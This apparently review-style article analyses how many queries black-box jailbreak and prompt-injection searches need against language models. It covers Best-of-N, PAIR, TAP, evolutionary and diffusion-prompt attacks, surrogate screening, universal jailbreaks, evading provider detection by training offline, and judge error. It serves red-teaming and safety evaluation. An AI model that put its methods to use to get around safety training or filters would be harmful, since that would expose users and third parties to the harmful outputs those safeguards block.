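If a judge's scores out of ten have a standard deviation of 1 and the new prompt raises the average by half a point, telling which prompt is better takes 63 queries per prompt.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, get a signal by asking the target model. They first tested this on images, using an open model whose internal scores they could check. When they asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, it answered almost entirely with 0, 5 or 95, which hid small improvements. When they asked it to compare two images, its choices agreed much better with the internal scores. It wrongly chose the new image only when the two scores were close. More often it missed a real improvement, which slows a search but doesn't move it to a worse image.

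Zhang and colleagues then used comparisons to guide image attacks, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model processes). These attacks took between 5 and 450 queries on average. Comparisons can also provide a signal on a plateau, because a model may compare two prompts that it would refuse to answer. But like token probabilities, comparisons don't show how a separate classifier will score a prompt.

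### Errors that more queries don't fix

Even random judging errors increase the number of queries needed to compare two prompts. Suppose a judge recognises 80% of real successes and wrongly passes 5% of failures. Prompts with true success rates of 1% and 2% then appear to succeed 5.75% and 6.5% of the time. Telling them apart takes about 16,000 queries per prompt, seven times as many as with a perfect judge.

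Real judges may do much worse on the answers that matter most to a search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels on 6,642 answers from attacks on four open models. A first judge had already flagged all of these answers as harmful, but people agreed on only 1,437, or 22%. (The paper gives the harmful share as 78%, which contradicts its own counts.) Four other judges did little better than chance on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. The study shows that a positive verdict is weak evidence of success. Judges may not be this poor on all answers, because the study left out everything the first judge had passed as safe, including most plain refusals.

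The paper reports that one judge, JailJudge, scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 above a harmless one 64% of the time for the GCG attack and 48% of the time for a version of GCG that optimises directly for a judge's score. Chance would give 50%. Across several attacks, human readers did not find the answers more harmful as the optimisation went on, so a search that relies on a judge's score can find answers that score higher without being more harmful.

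Two judges can also rank the same options differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a jailbreak that succeeded on 24% of requests against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a rule-based judge. A judge built on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% and 36%, which reverses the order. More queries would reduce the random error in all four figures but wouldn't show which ranking is correct.

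*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several positive verdicts for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of positives are real and the errors are independent, it takes 13 positives to be 95% sure that at least one is real. But the errors probably aren't independent. The paper found requests on which the judges were nearly unanimous and usually wrong, so 13 may be too few.

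## Repeated sampling without feedback

Best-of-N is the simplest search that uses no queries to compare prompts. It sends random variants of a request until the judge marks an answer as a successful jailbreak. It doesn't use failed answers to choose the next variant, so a long run of identical refusals doesn't misdirect the search.

### How long one request takes

Let *p* be the probability that one query succeeds, averaged over the variants the searcher might draw and the answers the target might sample. If the queries are independent and the target doesn't change, the chance that at least one of *N* succeeds is

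1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The average search takes 1/*p* queries. For a 95% chance of success, the probability that all *N* queries fail, (1 − *p*)^*N*, must fall to 0.05, so *N* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*). This is about 3/*p* when *p* is small, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. For *p* = 0.1%, the exact figure is 2,995. Individual searches vary widely at this *p*, with about one in twenty succeeding within 51 queries and another one in twenty needing more than 2,994.

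*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports that prompts that had succeeded got harmful answers only about 20% of the time when sent again. Trying each variant several times can take more queries than trying each once. Suppose one variant in 100 works 20% of the time and the others never work, so that *p* is 0.2%. Sending each variant once takes 500 queries on average. Sending each one up to ten times takes about 1,100, because most of the repeats go to variants that never work.

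If draws are independent, using a new random variant for each query is at least as likely to succeed as repeating one random variant for the same number of queries. The chance that a random variant fails *M* times in a row is the average of (1 − *q*)^*M* over variants with success rates *q*, which is at least the chance that *M* different variants all fail. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that sampling several answers per variant can still make an attack more compute-efficient. Any such gain has to come from savings in something other than queries, such as the computation needed to process each new prompt.

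### Best-of-N Jailbreaking

Hughes and colleagues took 159 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, and sent each one repeatedly with random changes to its letters and capitalisation. They stopped when an answer counted as a success or when they reached the limit of 10,000 queries for text and 7,200 for images and audio. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand each one it flagged, since even rare judging errors add up over thousands of queries. An answer counted as a success if it contained relevant information, even if incomplete.

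Within 10,000 text queries, the search succeeded on 89% of requests against GPT-4o, 78% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 50% against Gemini 1.5 Pro. A single unaltered query succeeded on 0.6% of requests against Claude and none against Gemini. These models date from 2024, and later ones may behave very differently.

Randomly altering the prompt contributed more to success than the randomness in the target's responses. Against Gemini 1.5 Pro, trying 500 altered prompts per request succeeded on 24% of requests, about 3.5 times as many as sending the plain request 500 times. Images were less effective than text in this kind of search, even though their nearly continuous values suit gradient estimation. With 7,200 queries each, text succeeded on 87% of requests against GPT-4o and images on 56%.

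Success kept rising with the budget, but ever more slowly. Hughes and colleagues fitted the success rate *S* with the curve

−log *S* = *C* × *N*^(−*b*),

which is a power law in *N*. When *S* is close to 1, −log *S* is almost equal to the share of requests still unbroken. The exponent *b* was similar for many models, while *C* varied considerably. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the paper gives success rates of 41% at 100 queries and 78% at 10,000, which together imply a *b* of about 0.28. Ten times the budget then cuts −log *S* roughly in half.

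The figures for small budgets may be too high. To avoid repeating the whole experiment, Hughes and colleagues shuffled the recorded outcomes for each request and averaged the results over 100 shuffles. But the search stopped at its first success, so if the record for a request ends there, shuffling can only move the success earlier. For a request with *p* = 0.1%, the true chance of success within 100 queries is 9.5%, but the shuffled estimate would average about 28%. Shuffling doesn't change the totals at the full budget.

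### Why mixed difficulty gives a power law

For a single request, the chance of failure falls exponentially with *N*, much faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how the average failure rate over many requests can fall much more slowly. The easy requests are jailbroken first, and the remaining ones have lower and lower values of *p*.

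A common way to describe such a mixture is a Beta distribution, a family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1 with two parameters, here *a* and *c*. Its average is *a*/(*a* + *c*). Among requests that have survived *j* queries, the chance that the next query succeeds is

*a* / (*a* + *c* + *j*).

This is about *a*/*j* when *j* is large, so each query removes about a fraction *a*/*j* of the surviving requests. Over *N* queries, those fractions add up to about *a* × ln *N* plus a constant. The logarithm of the surviving share therefore falls by about *a* × ln *N*, up to a constant, so the share falls as *N*^(−*a*).

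The table compares two sets of requests with the same average *p* of 1%. In one set, every request has a *p* of 1%. In the other, *p* follows a Beta distribution with *a* = 0.3 and *c* = 29.7.

| Queries per request | Unbroken if every *p* is 1% | Unbroken if *p* varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 34% |
| 10,000 | practically none | 17% |
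| 100,000 | practically none | 9% |

The two sets look almost the same after ten queries but completely different after a thousand. At large *N*, using ten times as many queries halves the share of requests in the mixed set that remain unbroken, because 10^(−0.3) is 0.50. Reducing that share from 17% to about 1% would take four more tenfold increases, to 100 million queries per request.

In a mixture like this, the average of 1/*p* over the requests is infinite when *a* is 1 or less, so the measured average query count depends on the query budget. In the example, the average number of queries spent per request is about 2,400 with a budget of 10,000 and about 12,400 with a budget of 100,000. The median is about 270 for both budgets.

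Distributions other than the Beta can also produce a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the share of requests with *p* below a small value *x* is proportional to *x*^*b*, then −log *S* falls as *N*^(−*b*) for large *N*. The converse also holds under mild conditions. They reanalyzed the Best-of-N data and found that, for most models, the estimated values of *p* near zero roughly followed this pattern. A close relative of the Beta distribution with an adjustable maximum fit best, because the highest *p* in a set was often only 0.01 or 0.1.

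Schaeffer and colleagues' account also explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception, with success rising faster than any power law. They point out that every request jailbroke the model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise in the average success rate.

Later work disagrees about how success grows at larger budgets. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that success grows slowly, at a polynomial rate, for plain requests, but exponentially when the attacker adds an adversarial prompt injection. If attempts are independent, the injection would have to raise the per-attempt success probability *p* well above 0 for even the hardest requests to produce this change.

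*Escaping Alignment* disputes that success follows a clean power law, and argues that reported switches to exponential growth could result from the datasets having few requests. Any finite set does eventually switch to an exponential, because only the hardest request is left, but this can't explain every early switch. With 159 requests drawn from the mixture in the table, about 28 would still be unbroken after 10,000 queries, and the hardest would typically have a *p* of around one in a billion. The explanation is more plausible for targets already broken on nearly every request.

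### Forecasting large budgets from small ones

A tester who can run only 100 queries per request may want to know how often an attacker with 10,000 would succeed. Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 text queries and predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Forecasts from 1,000 queries to 7,200 were off by an average of 6.3 points for images and 2.5 for audio.

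The forecasts were consistently too low for the most vulnerable models, which is dangerous in a safety test because it understates the risk. The shuffled records may have caused this by inflating success at small *N*, which would make the fitted curve too flat and the forecast at large *N* too low.

A tester can estimate the distribution of *p* and calculate success at any *N* from it, instead of extending a curve. Many requests will have no successes, though, so the tester can't tell whether their *p* is tiny or zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fit the distribution so that it predicts the right number of requests with no successes, without measuring *p* for each one. On simulated data, their method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of ordinary curve fitting, which needed between 100 and 10,000 times as much computation to match it.

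*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) takes a similar approach with a Beta distribution. In a simulation with 159 requests, *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 4, the method recovered the parameters without many attempts per request. The test was favourable because the simulated values of *p* came from the kind of distribution the method assumes. According to the paper, the parameters describe one set of requests under one testing procedure, and a different set could change every forecast.

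The same model can be used to make a forecast for a single request. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), which studies repeated attempts at 57 mathematics problems, starts from a shared Beta distribution and updates it for each problem. After *u* successes in *m* attempts, the parameters become *a* + *u* and *c* + *m* − *u*. If the same updating is applied to the mixture in the table, a request that has failed 100 times has a 16% chance of breaking in the next 100 queries, compared with 36% for an untried request.

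All of these forecasts depend on an assumption about requests too hard for the test to measure. Suppose a tester knows only that 64% of requests survive 100 queries. The share surviving 1,000 could be anywhere from 0.64^10, or 1.2%, if every request has the same *p*, to 64%, if all the survivors have *p* = 0. No mix of *p* values can give a lower share, since the average of the tenth powers is never less than the tenth power of the average. The Beta example gives 34%, but the test result alone is consistent with any value in that range.

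Hughes and colleagues suggest that their search may eventually jailbreak any request. The form of their fitted curve makes the predicted success rate approach 100%, because *N*^(−*b*) always shrinks towards zero as *N* grows. If 5% of the requests could never succeed, the true curve would level off at 95%, and a tester might not see this at small budgets.

### Success within *k* attempts

Public tests now often report the chance of at least one success within a fixed number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker of AI hazards on 1 December 2026. It also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what they report.

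One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures indirect prompt injection, where hidden instructions are meant to hijack an AI agent. This differs from a jailbreak, but the chance of success over repeated attempts is calculated the same way. iAfrica reports that the chance of compromise within 15 attacks ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

If every attack had the same chance of success, the rate per attempt would be

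*p* = 1 − (1 − *S*)^(1/15).

This gives about 0.16% for Gemini and 17% for Nemotron. The reported scores differ by a factor of 41, but these rates differ by a factor of 112, because a score near 100% can't rise much. By the same formula, an attacker would need about 1,930 attempts for a 95% chance of success against Gemini and 16 against Nemotron.

The assumption behind these figures is doubtful. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* says the score covers 15 different attacks, and attacks vary in strength. In a red-teaming competition run with Gray Swan, NIST found that attacks effective against robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way around. Success rates also vary by setting. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment,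 and that rates differed by an order of magnitude across the four settings Anthropic tested.

Results at more than one value of *k* can directly test the assumption of an equal *p*. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. An equal *p* of 4.7% would give 38% with ten attempts and more than 99% with 100. A Beta distribution fitted to the first two results comes closer, but still predicts about 85% with 100 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports 0.2% with one attempt on the newer model and 2.0% with 15, where an equal *p* would give about 3%. In both cases, success grew more slowly than an equal *p* would predict. The figure of 1,930 attempts against Gemini may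 therefore be much too low for the harder scenarios.

What counts as an attempt also varies within the same tracker. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores safeguards against chemical and biological misuse by the chance that one attempt breaks them, which is 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Some of these attacks are conversations of several turns, so one attempt can take several queries. In the company's public red-teaming competitions, each message from a participant counts as an attempt.

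In the November 2026 competition, the average success rate was a poor guide to how individual participants did. The 4,508 participants sent 5.7 million messages, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have only a 6% chance of getting no breaks. Yet 74% of participants never got one. Some of them probably sent only a few messages, but differences in skill and choice of target could also explain the result.

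Random sampling can also find universal jailbreaks. The research nonprofit FAR.AI randomly assembled attacks from more than 60 published techniques and ran 1,000 against each of four models. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on over three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about one per 16 attacks and one per 56, respectively. Each attack takes many queries. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. By the 3/*N* rule for failed searches, fewer than about 0.3% of such attacks are universal for either model, with 95% confidence.

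## How prior knowledge cuts the count

Random sampling works only because its prompts aren't random strings of tokens. Best-of-N sends variants of the harmful request itself, and FAR.AI built its attacks from techniques that other people had already published. Suppose that a proposal distribution, the source from which a search draws its next prompt, puts a total probability *m* on prompts that succeed. Independent draws then need an average of

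1/*m*

queries. With *m* = 0.05 that is 20 queries, whatever the size of the space.

Suppose a searcher knew only that each 20-token prompt had one chance in 10⁵⁰ of working. By the counting argument, a search with yes/no answers would need at least 166 queries for an even chance of success. If failures gave no information, it would need about 7 × 10⁴⁹. Drawing prompts from a source with *m* = 0.05 takes 14 queries for the same chance. The source in effect supplies about 162 bits of information, log₂(0.05 / 10⁻⁵⁰), before the first query.

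This is consistent with the lower bounds, which concern the worst target in a class, whereas *m* describes one source and one target. A source that writes only fluent English has *m* = 0 against a target whose only jailbreak is gibberish, so it never succeeds. A searcher who doesn't know which of two sources is better can alternate between them, which takes at most about twice as many queries as using the better one alone.

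### Language models that write the candidates

A language model can be such a source. Chao, Robey and colleagues introduced PAIR in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023). In PAIR, an attacker model writes a prompt, the target answers and a judge scores the answer. The attacker model then reads all three and writes a revised prompt. Each candidate prompt uses one query to the target, while other models do the writing and judging. A later method, TAP, explores revisions as a branching tree. It prunes unlikely branches to save queries, as Chen, Meng and colleagues explain in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal* (2026).

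Revising a prompt helps if it raises *m* from one attempt to the next. In PAIR, though, most of the efficiency seems to come from the attacker model's early guesses. Chao and colleagues ran 30 conversations per request with up to three prompts in each, for a maximum of 90 queries. When they tried longer conversations, success was most likely on the first or second prompt, with diminishing returns after that. Revision may still help, because the easy requests succeed early and the later prompts are tried only on the harder ones.

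They also tested how much the attacker model's instructions contribute. Removing the example prompts, the plainest form of prior knowledge, cut success from 93% to 76% of 100 requests. Removing the step in which the attacker model assesses its own progress cut success from 93% to 87%, a small drop that could be due to chance.

PAIR divides its conversations among three general persuasion strategies. In separate tests against Vicuna, an open model, one strategy found 82 jailbreaks, nearly as many as the 88 that all three found together. Someone who knew this in advance could have used that strategy alone, but dividing queries equally among three strategies takes at most about three times as many queries as using the best one.

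### Screening candidates before sending them

A surrogate model can discard poor candidates before they reach the target. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 works, and the surrogate keeps 80% of those that work and 5% of those that don't. Working prompts then make up 1.6% of what it keeps, so the search needs about 63 queries instead of 1,000. The search has to generate about 1,250 candidates to produce those 63, but generating and screening them uses only the searcher's own computation. With these error rates, screening can cut the count by at most a factor of 16 (0.8/0.05). If the surrogate predicts poorly what the target blocks, it may discard every prompt that would have worked.

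Screening depends on different models refusing similar prompts. Chen and colleagues measured how strongly the internal states of several open models pointed towards refusal on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. The rank correlation between pairs of models was often close to 0.90.

Part of that agreement is trivial, because almost any two models can separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If half the prompts were harmful and two models agreed only on which half, the correlation would still be 0.75. To reach 0.90, they would need a correlation of about 0.6 within each half. A search needs the models to agree about different wordings of the same request, which even the correlation within each half doesn't quite measure.

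The attack uses a surrogate to decide which changes to a prompt are worth a query, and its results are better evidence that surrogates help. With a limit of 25 queries, it succeeded on 84% of requests against GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Using a different surrogate changed the success rate by no more than 3%.

### Starting from prompts that have worked

Evolutionary search starts from known examples, alters or combines them, keeps the ones that score best and repeats. GPTFuzz, one such method, is named after fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it altered inputs. The approach saves queries if slightly changed versions of a working prompt work more often than new prompts written from scratch.

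Unless a surrogate scores the candidate prompts, most of the scoring requires querying the target. A population of 50 prompts over 20 generations takes 1,000 queries. People write the starting examples before the search begins, and their work may account for most of its success. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (Lüdke, Wollschläger et al., 2025) says that AutoDAN, an older evolutionary attack, owes its effectiveness mainly to its human-written starting point and that the search adds only a modest improvement.

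Known examples can also be useless against a different target. Chao and colleagues tried ten popular human-written templates, which worked on an average of 56% of requests against Vicuna and on 0% against Llama 2 and two Claude models. A searcher needs about two queries when *m* = 0.56, but more queries won't help when *m* = 0.

### Drawing prompts to fit an answer

Most language models predict an answer from a prompt, but an attacker starts with the harmful answer they want and has to find a prompt that produces it. Lüdke and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which learns prompts and answers together and can fill in missing text anywhere. Given a harmful answer, it can therefore generate prompts that might have led to it. The attack generates all its prompts without access to the target. Testing each prompt takes one query, and the attacker can send the same batch to any number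 of targets.

The argument for the method is probabilistic. Let *q* be the distribution of naturally occurring text and *y*\* the harmful answer. Call a prompt good if the judge would give the text that naturally follows it an average score of at least τ. Let α be the share of good prompts among those that naturally precede *y*\*.

The argument needs two fidelity assumptions, both stated in terms of total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. The surrogate must draw prompts for *y*\* from a distribution within ε₁ of the natural one. The target must answer every prompt from a distribution within ε₂ of the natural one. If both distances are close to zero, the chance that at least one of *N* prompts succeeds is about

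1 − (1 − α)^*N*.

This is the earlier formula for repeated sampling, with α as the chance that one query succeeds.

When the distances aren't negligible, the theorem guarantees a chance of at least

1 − (1 − (α′ − ε₁))^*N*,

where α′ is the share of natural prompts that score at least τ + ε₂. It applies only if α′ is at least ε₁. Suppose α′ is 0.05. With ε₁ = 0.03, the effective *m* is at least 0.02, and the search needs at most 50 queries on average. With ε₁ = 0.05, the guaranteed chance is zero for any number of queries.

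These assumptions are very strong, though Lüdke and colleagues call them mild and cite Pinsker's inequality to justify them. The inequality says that the total variation distance is at most √(*D*/2), where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in natural logarithms. It guarantees an ε₁ below 0.05 only if *D* is below 0.005 for the whole prompt, or 0.00025 per token for a 20-token prompt. No language model is likely to match natural text that closely.

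The assumption about the target is worse, because developers train models to depart from natural text on these prompts. Suppose harmful text would naturally follow a prompt 90% of the time, but the target refuses 99% of the time. Then ε₂ is at least 0.89. With a threshold τ of 0.5, a prompt would have to score at least 1.39 to qualify, but scores can't exceed 1, so the theorem provides no guarantee.

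Lüdke and colleagues accept that safety-trained models deviate in this way. They reply that training shrinks the set of working prompts without emptying it, and that the attack's measured success shows how much of the set remains. This is a reasonable reading of the data, but if α comes from the attack's own success rate, the argument reduces to the 1/*m* formula, which holds for any source of prompts, including random letters. The theorem doesn't explain why *m* is large for safety-trained models, though it doesn't imply that *m* must be small either.

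The experiments do support the looser idea that a better model of natural text makes a better source. Of three diffusion models, those trained on more text did better against the hardest targets, although one was also trained differently. Versions fine-tuned to answer questions did poorly, apparently because they had lost the ability to work backwards from an answer.

The paper refers to "only a few" samples, but its main experiments used 2,000 prompts per request. Against GPT-5, 100 prompts per request succeeded on 53% of requests. If every request had the same per-query success rate *m*, then *m* would be about 0.75%, or one success in roughly 130 queries.

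### When the source and the target disagree

A developer can lower *m* by training the target on what the source produces. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) did this with prompts from a diffusion model in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. The diffusion attack's success rate fell from 98% to 32% against Llama 3 8B and from 99% to 14% against Qwen2.5 14B. The retrained models also refused more harmless questions that sound dangerous, and their scores on one test of such questions fell from 66% to 46% and from 75% to 46%.

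One variant of the experiment shows how much *m* depends on its source. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on the diffusion prompts without perturbing its embeddings, the other part of their method, the diffusion attack succeeded on only 23% of requests, but Best-of-N still succeeded on 88%. The same target can therefore have a low count for one source and a high count for another.

One explanation for why some prompts transfer between models is that working prompts come in two kinds. Some exploit a quirk of one model and rarely work on others. Others resemble text that commonly leads to harmful answers, and these tend to work on several models because developers train on much of the same text.

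How well prompts transfer also depends on which model the searcher started with. Chao and colleagues found that 71% of the PAIR prompts that had worked on GPT-4 also worked on Vicuna, but only 27% of those that had worked on Vicuna also worked on GPT-4. If each prompt were an independent draw, a searcher who collects jailbreaks on Vicuna would need about four queries per success against GPT-4. The Vicuna prompts worked on Llama 2 only 1% of the time, which would mean about 100 queries per success. These rates cover only requests that had already succeeded on the first model, and those are probably the easier ones.

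### Paying once for many requests

All the counts so far are for single requests, but a universal jailbreak spreads its cost over many. Let *U* be the number of queries needed to find it, *c* the number each later request then takes, and *s* the number that a separate search would take for each request. For *R* requests, the universal jailbreak costs *U* + *cR* queries and separate searches cost *sR*, so the universal jailbreak is cheaper once

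*R* > *U*/(*s* − *c*).

Suppose finding a universal jailbreak takes *U* = 100,000 queries and using it takes *c* = 2 queries per request. If a separate search for each request would take 1,000 queries, the universal jailbreak uses fewer queries in total from the 101st request. If a separate search would take 20, it uses fewer only from the 5,556th. Over 10,000 requests, the universal jailbreak averages 12 queries per request, most of them from the initial search. If the developer discovers and blocks it, the attacker needs another *U* queries to find a new one.

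*Boundary Point Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a search that optimises one prefix against models guarded by a classifier, then reuses it across many harmful requests.

An attacker can also train a model to write the prompts and reuse it across requests. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, trained a diffusion model on 60 harmful requests to favour prompts whose answers a judge scored as harmful, then tested it on 40 new requests. One target was a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a form of training meant to interrupt harmful answers. Within 512 queries per request, the model succeeded on 72% of the new requests, compared with 25% for the original diffusion model.

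The training queries don't have to go to the final target. GLM-5.3-Flash is a commercial model whose provider adds a content filter without disclosing the details. With 128 queries per request, a prompt-writing model trained entirely on an open Qwen model succeeded on 92.5% of requests against GLM-5.3-Flash. A model trained on GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded on 85%, and the untrained model succeeded on 27.5%. The percentages suggest a test of 40 requests, in which case the two trained models differ by only three requests, which chance could easily explain. In the Qwen case, *U* required computation by the attacker but no queries to the commercial provider.

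Moving queries offline also avoids detection. Limbach and colleagues had planned to test OpenAI's models, but OpenAI suspended their account during preliminary experiments, even though they held a research access grant for this kind of testing. In their other transfer tests, success fell when the training and target models differed greatly in robustness, whichever was stronger.

### Good search or weak target

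A count of 20 queries may reflect a good source of prompts, a target that almost any prompt would jailbreak, or a judge that counts too many responses as jailbreaks. A tester can tell the first two apart by running one search against several targets and several searches against one target.

Chao and colleagues report that PAIR, their jailbreak search method, took an average of 10.0 queries per success against Vicuna and 13.7 against Claude Instant. These averages leave out failed requests, so they don't show how much harder Claude Instant was to jailbreak. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests against Vicuna and 3% against Claude Instant. If each failed request used all 90 allowed queries, the total per success was about 22 queries against Vicuna and 2,900 against Claude Instant.

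Changing the model that wrote the prompts made much less difference than changing the target. Using GPT-3.5 instead of Mixtral as the attacker model raised the total queries per success against Vicuna from about 22 to 69, a factor of three, compared with a factor of about 130 between targets. The models are old, and the attacker models all used PAIR's method, so a very different source of prompts might matter more. FAR.AI's randomly assembled attacks show a similar spread among more recent targets, from dozens of universal jailbreaks to none.

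Hu and colleagues sent each harmful request repeatedly without rewording it, and eventually got a harmful answer for 33% of requests from the original Llama 3 8B and 27% from Qwen2.5 14B. The success rate of any search method tested on these models therefore includes requests that need no rewording.

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the lowest counts, with an average success rate of 89.8% at only ten queries per request across five open models and two sets of requests. Its method also beat earlier automated attacks, which is evidence of a better search. But the 89.8% depends as much on how easily those five models can be jailbroken as on the quality of the search.

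A lenient judge can produce a low query count without any jailbreak. If a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed answers, a search against a target that never complies will report a success after 20 queries on average. In a test on 100 hand-labelled answers, PAIR's judge wrongly passed 7% of the harmless ones. But it passed none of the roughly 9,000 answers that PAIR got from Claude 2, so its error rate on that model's refusals was probably below 0.04%. The judge seems to make its mistakes on answers that partly comply, which a weak target is more likely to give.

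The diffusion attack looks much weaker under a stricter test. Lüdke and colleagues report a 98% success rate against a version of Llama 3 8B trained to resist attacks. Limbach and colleagues found a bug in the original attack code, which its authors have since fixed. They tested a corrected version with a higher threshold for success and 512 queries instead of 2,000, and it succeeded on about 20% of requests against the same model. They also used a different diffusion model and shorter prompts, so the drop has several possible causes. One of the team labelled a sample of the answers by hand and found that automated judges had overstated success rates by as much as 213%.

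## Measured query counts and how far they compare

Researchers have no standard rule for counting queries, so the same search against the same target can produce published counts that differ by more than tenfold. Judges' mistakes also distort the counts, raising some and lowering others.

### What goes into a count

Suppose a search tries 100 harmful requests, with a limit of 60 queries for each. It succeeds on 50 of them, and the mean over those successes is 10 queries. The other 50 requests take 60 queries each. The whole run therefore takes 500 + 3,000 = 3,500 queries, which is 35 per request and 70 per success.

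If a share *S* of requests succeeds after *m* queries on average, and the search abandons the rest after *B* queries, the total per success is

*m* + *B* × (1 − *S*)/*S*.

The mean over successes measures how many queries a search takes when it works. An attacker with a list of requests has to make the total number of queries, including those in failed searches.

The cap can make these two figures very different. If the search stopped after 600 queries instead of 60 and no further request succeeded, the mean over successes would still be 10, but the total per success would be 610. If ten of the harder requests succeeded, after 300 queries on average, the mean over successes would rise to 58, and the search would look almost six times slower because it had succeeded on more requests.

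Papers also differ in which calls they count. Each PAIR candidate takes one call to the attacker model, one to the target and one to the judge, so 70 queries to the target mean 210 calls in all. Only the target calls count towards the target provider's limits and abuse detection, but whoever runs the attack may have to pay for all three kinds of call.

### How judge errors change the count

A judge that passes some failed answers ends some searches too early. Suppose the judge in the example wrongly passes 1% of failed answers. Over 60 queries, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, so about 23 of the 50 failed requests now count as successes. The total queries per success fall from 70 to about 38, which makes the search look better. The mean over successes rises from 10 to about 15, which makes it look worse, because the false successes come later on average than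 the real ones.

Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard as PAIR's judge because it wrongly counted only 7% of harmless answers as jailbreaks, although it missed 47% of the real ones. Of the six judges they compared, GPT-4 agreed with human experts most often, on 88% of answers, but it wrongly counted 16% of harmless answers as jailbreaks. If Llama Guard's misses were independent, a PAIR search would need almost two real successes on average before it stopped. These misses raise the published query counts and false successes lower them, and it isn't clear which effect is larger.

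The share of reported successes that are false also depends on how often queries really succeed against the target. Suppose a judge passes every real success and 1% of failures. About 8% of the reported successes are false if one query in ten really succeeds, and 91% are false if one in 1,000 does.

In *Break Me If You Can* (Kulshreshtha, Su and colleagues, 2026), two experts reviewed 120 answers that the paper's judges had flagged as successes and confirmed 94.2% of them. All 120 came from GPT-5.1 and Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's own attack succeeded on nearly every request to these two models, so the judges had few failures to mistake for successes. The confirmed share could be much lower on a more robust model, such as Claude Opus 4.5.

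### PAIR and TAP, first reported and re-measured

In the original experiments, the mean number of queries in PAIR's successful attacks ranged from 10.0 on Vicuna to 56.0 on Llama 2, with a cap of 90. *Tree of Attacks* (2023) reports that TAP often needed fewer than 30 queries on average, with a cap of 400. In January 2026, Kulshreshtha and colleagues reported 35.3 calls per success for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, compared with 7.9 to 11.7 for three newer methods that spread the attack over several conversation turns.

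The table sets these counts beside two others. Best-of-N has no mean in it because Hughes and colleagues reported success within a fixed budget.

| Search and source | Year | Target | Feedback used | Cap per request | Reported figure | Rule of counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | 2023, revised 2024 | Vicuna | Text and verdict | 90 | 10.0 | Target calls, successes only |
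| PAIR, Chao and colleagues | 2023, revised 2024 | GPT-4 | Text and verdict | 90 | 23.7 | Target calls, successes only |
| TAP, *Tree of Attacks* | 2023 | Several models | Text and score | 400 | Often under 30 | Average target calls |
| PAIR, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 2026 | Eleven models | Text and verdict | Set by the method | 35.3 | Target and attacker calls, successes only |
| TAP, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 2026 | Eleven models | Text and score | Set by the method | 26.4 | Target and attacker calls, successes only |
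| ActorBreaker, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 2026 | Eleven models | Text | Set by the method | 11.7 | Target and attacker calls, successes only |
| X-Teaming, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 2026 | Eleven models | Text | Set by the method | 9.5 | Target and attacker calls, successes only |
| SLIP, Kulshreshtha and colleagues | 2026 | Eleven models | Text and verdict | Set by the method | 7.9 | Target calls and format repairs, successes only |
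| GCG, Chao and colleagues | 2024 | Vicuna | Gradients and exact scores | 256,000 | 256,000 | Candidates scored on a local copy |
| Best-of-N, Hughes and colleagues | 2024 | GPT-4o | Verdict, only to stop | 10,000 | 89% of requests broken | Target calls within the cap |

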